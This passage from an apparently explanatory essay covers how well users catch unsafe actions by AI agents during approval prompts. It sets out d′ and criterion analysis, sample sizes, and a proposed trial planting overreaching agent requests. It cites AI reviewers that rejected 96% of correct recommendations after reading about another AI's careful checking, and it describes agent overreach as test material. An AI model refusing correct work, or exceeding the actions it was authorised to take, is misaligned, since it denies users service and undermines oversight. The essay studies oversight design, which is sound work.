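With the conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests and 10 of 120 legitimate ones. That gives d′ = z(0.450) − z(0.083) = −0.126 + 1.383 ≈ 1.26. The same calculation for the other screens gives:

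| | Conventional prompt | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (H) | 45.0% | 67.5% | 75.8% |
| Legitimate requests refused (F) | 8.3% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The ledger's users were better than users of the conventional prompt at telling legitimate requests from unsafe ones, but they were also more suspicious. If users of the conventional prompt had refused 14.2% of legitimate requests without judging any better, they would have approved about 43% of the unsafe ones instead of 55%. Suspicion alone could therefore account for about 12 of the 31 percentage points separating the two screens' approval rates for unsafe requests, and a provider could make users suspicious more easily by using an alarming colour.

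Design can change people's criterion without changing how well they discriminate. In Benk and Miller's experiment, an AI recommendation made people accept a theme on weaker evidence but had no significant effect on d′, the measure of discrimination. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their criterion was no different.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found an extreme case when they used language models instead of people as reviewers. The models had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. When the models read a longer account of how carefully another AI had checked its work, they still caught at least 99% of the errors, but the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. A test made up only of bad recommendations would not have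 shown this increase.

### What pooling ignores

The d′ values above treat the 20 people who used each screen as one person, which can be badly misleading. Two reviewers can each have a d′ of 2.0 even if one is much more suspicious than the other. For example, the trusting one might refuse 50% of unsafe requests and 2.3% of legitimate ones, while the suspicious one refuses 97.7% and 50%. Together they would refuse 73.9% and 26.1%, which gives a pooled d′ of only 1.28. So a screen can raise the pooled d′ just by making people more alike in how suspicious they are.

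Pooling also hides differences in difficulty between requests and the uncertainty in the result. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ledger's advantage over the log would be about −0.35 to 0.69, so the data do not show which screen gives better discrimination.

Calculating d′ for each person does not solve the problem when each sees only six unsafe requests. Many people will refuse all six, and z(1) is infinite. A common repair, used in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of unsafe requests. Here that gives 11/12. This keeps d′ finite but makes it depend heavily on N. A better method is a statistical model that estimates the differences between people and the difficulty of each request together. Hossain and colleagues fitted such a model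 to the approval decisions, though not to d′.

### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose that the unsafe approval rates for the log and the ledger, 32.5% and 24.2%, are the true ones, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. The number of unsafe decisions they need for each screen is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

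where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. With p₁ = 0.325 and p₂ = 0.242, n is about 460. Hossain and colleagues had 120.

At six unsafe requests per person, 460 decisions would take 77 people per screen instead of 20. Even that is too few, because the formula assumes that decisions are independent, and a person who carelessly approves one bad request will probably approve the next. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions. With m = 6 and a guess of 0.2 for ρ, that doubles the requirement to 920 decisions, or about 153 people per screen.

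### A trial of the travel contract

In a trial large enough to settle the question, four groups could receive the same contract and checking software and differ only in the text they read before approving.

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| Formal | The three clauses in logic, with a key to the symbols |
| Summary | An accurate account in ordinary language |
| Examples | The same summary with paired borderline cases |
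| Inaccurate | A summary that promises too much, such as "never spend more than $500" |

The inaccurate summary is included to check that the test works. If people given it predict the assistant's behaviour as well as people given the accurate one, then either nobody reads the summaries or the questions do not measure what people learn from them. The two summaries should have the same length and tone, so that they differ only in the false promises. All four groups can open the full contract, so researchers can see who discovers the false promises.

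The trial needs about 800 adults who are planning a trip, with 200 in each group so that almost a quarter can drop out. The FDA advises researchers to exclude as few people as possible, to include enough people who read poorly, and to test reading directly, because education level does not reliably show how well someone reads. A computer assigns each person to a group at random, balancing the groups for reading skill.

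Unlike Yan's short simulation, this trial lasts four weeks and involves real money. Each participant gets $100 towards a real trip, with the budget clause scaled down to match, and keeps whatever is left. The assistant asks the participant to approve about ten actions a day, roughly 300 in all. Six of these are planted requests that go beyond what the person asked for. The trial's length matters because people try harder in a laboratory. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study said they would check an agent's work less thoroughly in everyday life.

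Participants answer the prediction questions just after approving the contract, and again after four weeks. Before the trial starts, the researchers publish a plan that states the main comparison, the main measures, the pass marks and the rules for excluding participants. Without such a plan, four groups and six measures allow 36 comparisons between pairs of groups, and about two of them would look significant by chance even if the text made no difference.

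### Why bad requests must be rare

Half of the requests in the ledger experiment were unsafe. In a real mailbox the share may be far below 1%, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons of rare and more common targets from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people were much less ready to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell whether a target was present did not reliably change. The true shift in readiness may be smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest effects.

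If approval works similarly, the ledger's results are too optimistic. If its users kept their d′ of 1.77 but their criterion rose from 0.19 to 1.0, they would refuse only about 3% of legitimate requests but approve 54% of unsafe ones. That is as bad as the conventional prompt was when half of the requests were unsafe.

In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Users of an agent rarely get such feedback, so the trial should not tell participants immediately after they answer that a request was planted.

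### A pass mark chosen beforehand

The trial can show which of the four texts works best, but even that one may not be good enough. The FDA asks companies to set a target in advance for each critical message, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. A label passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target.

Suppose the target for the hotel case is 80%. If 168 of 200 people (84%) predict it correctly, the interval runs from about 78% to 88%, and the summary fails. With 176 correct answers (88%), the interval runs from about 83% to 92%, and the summary passes. The provider should not set the target alone, since it would gain from a low one.

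Each critical case needs its own passing score. Yang and colleagues describe a test, with 710 people, of a label for naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. 98.2% understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81.1% understood the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the dose and calling for help. The label met six of its eight targets, and an average score would have hidden the two it missed. In the same way, a good result for the $60 transfer could hide a bad one for the hotel.

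People who pass the test may still not act on what they know. The FDA warns that comprehension does not predict behaviour, and Yang and colleagues found no study directly showing that better leaflets reduce medication errors. The trial therefore also counts how many planted requests people approve.

### The ethics of planted errors

The planted requests deceive people, and the inaccurate summary misleads a quarter of the participants about their own money. An ethics committee could reasonably allow this if nobody can suffer real harm and no method without deception would answer the question. As in Anthropic's trial, a planted action should never run, even if someone approves it. The software can deduct the price of an approved lounge pass from the $100 without buying one. No planted email should reach a real hotel, because its staff have not agreed to take part.

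Participants should know before they join that the researchers will withhold some details, that some requests may be staged and that they could lose part of the $100. This warning will make them somewhat more careful than ordinary users, so the trial will probably underestimate how common unsafe approvals are. Afterwards, the researchers should tell participants which requests were staged, correct the false summary, return any money participants lost and let them withdraw their data. Correcting the summary is especially important for anyone who might keep using a similar assistant.

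Airports already test security screeners with planted errors. Software adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a bag and displays a notice that it was fictitious as soon as the screener spots it. Screeners whose monthly results are too low need more training. A company could test its customers similarly, but it should ask them first. It should never use a poor result to argue that a customer must bear her own losses, because the test is meant to protect her.

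### Teaching to the test

Planted cases can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls in a series of displays, only one in ten of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment with two possible targets, T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays had contained it.

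An agent's users might similarly learn to notice surprise purchases but still overlook a filter that hides their mail. The trial should therefore plant several kinds of overreach and save at least one kind for the last week. Users would also learn much less from six planted requests among 300 than from 50.

Providers can also teach to the test. If a provider knows that the test includes the hotel bill, it can print that answer on the screen, and people will pass without understanding what "payment" means. The examples group in particular must be tested on cases that its screen does not show, such as a hire car payable at the desk. An independent body could keep a large collection of cases and draw new ones for every test. The provider could still explain the hotel bill prominently, which would be good for its customers.

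### When someone fails the check

Researchers often discard the answers of people who fail a comprehension check, on the grounds that they were not paying attention. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that did so after the experimental treatment, and showed that this can seriously bias the results.

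In the travel trial, perhaps 30 of the 200 people who read the formal text would pass, compared with 140 of those who read the summary. The 30 would include unusually many programmers and very careful readers. If they then approved fewer planted requests than the 140, temporal logic would seem to protect people better than English. Even with equal pass rates, different kinds of people may pass in each group. The main analysis should therefore include everyone in the group the computer assigned them to, whether or not they passed. Researchers can screen out inattentive people before the assignment.

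Outside a trial, the provider has to decide what a customer who fails the test may do. Some medical researchers explain the study again and retest. In *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*, patients who fail three times may not take part. In *Protocol for combined N-of-1 trials to assess cerebellar neurostimulation for movement disorders*, if a patient still fails, the researchers ask someone else to consent for them.

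Neither rule suits a travel assistant well. A person who misunderstands the budget clause can still make decisions about her own holiday, and shutting her out would deny her a useful service because the provider wrote a confusing screen. She could choose "Search only" or the narrower limits, which match what she thought she was approving. If she wants the wider limits, the provider can explain the clause again and ask her about a new case.

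Retesting makes it easier to pass by guessing, though. Someone who guesses at a single yes-or-no question has an 87.5% chance of passing within three attempts. If she must answer five new questions correctly on each attempt, the chance falls to about 9%, but the check takes longer and she can fail an attempt through one honest slip. A provider could reserve the longer check for permissions that could seriously harm her, and ask her to explain her answer when the stakes are lower.
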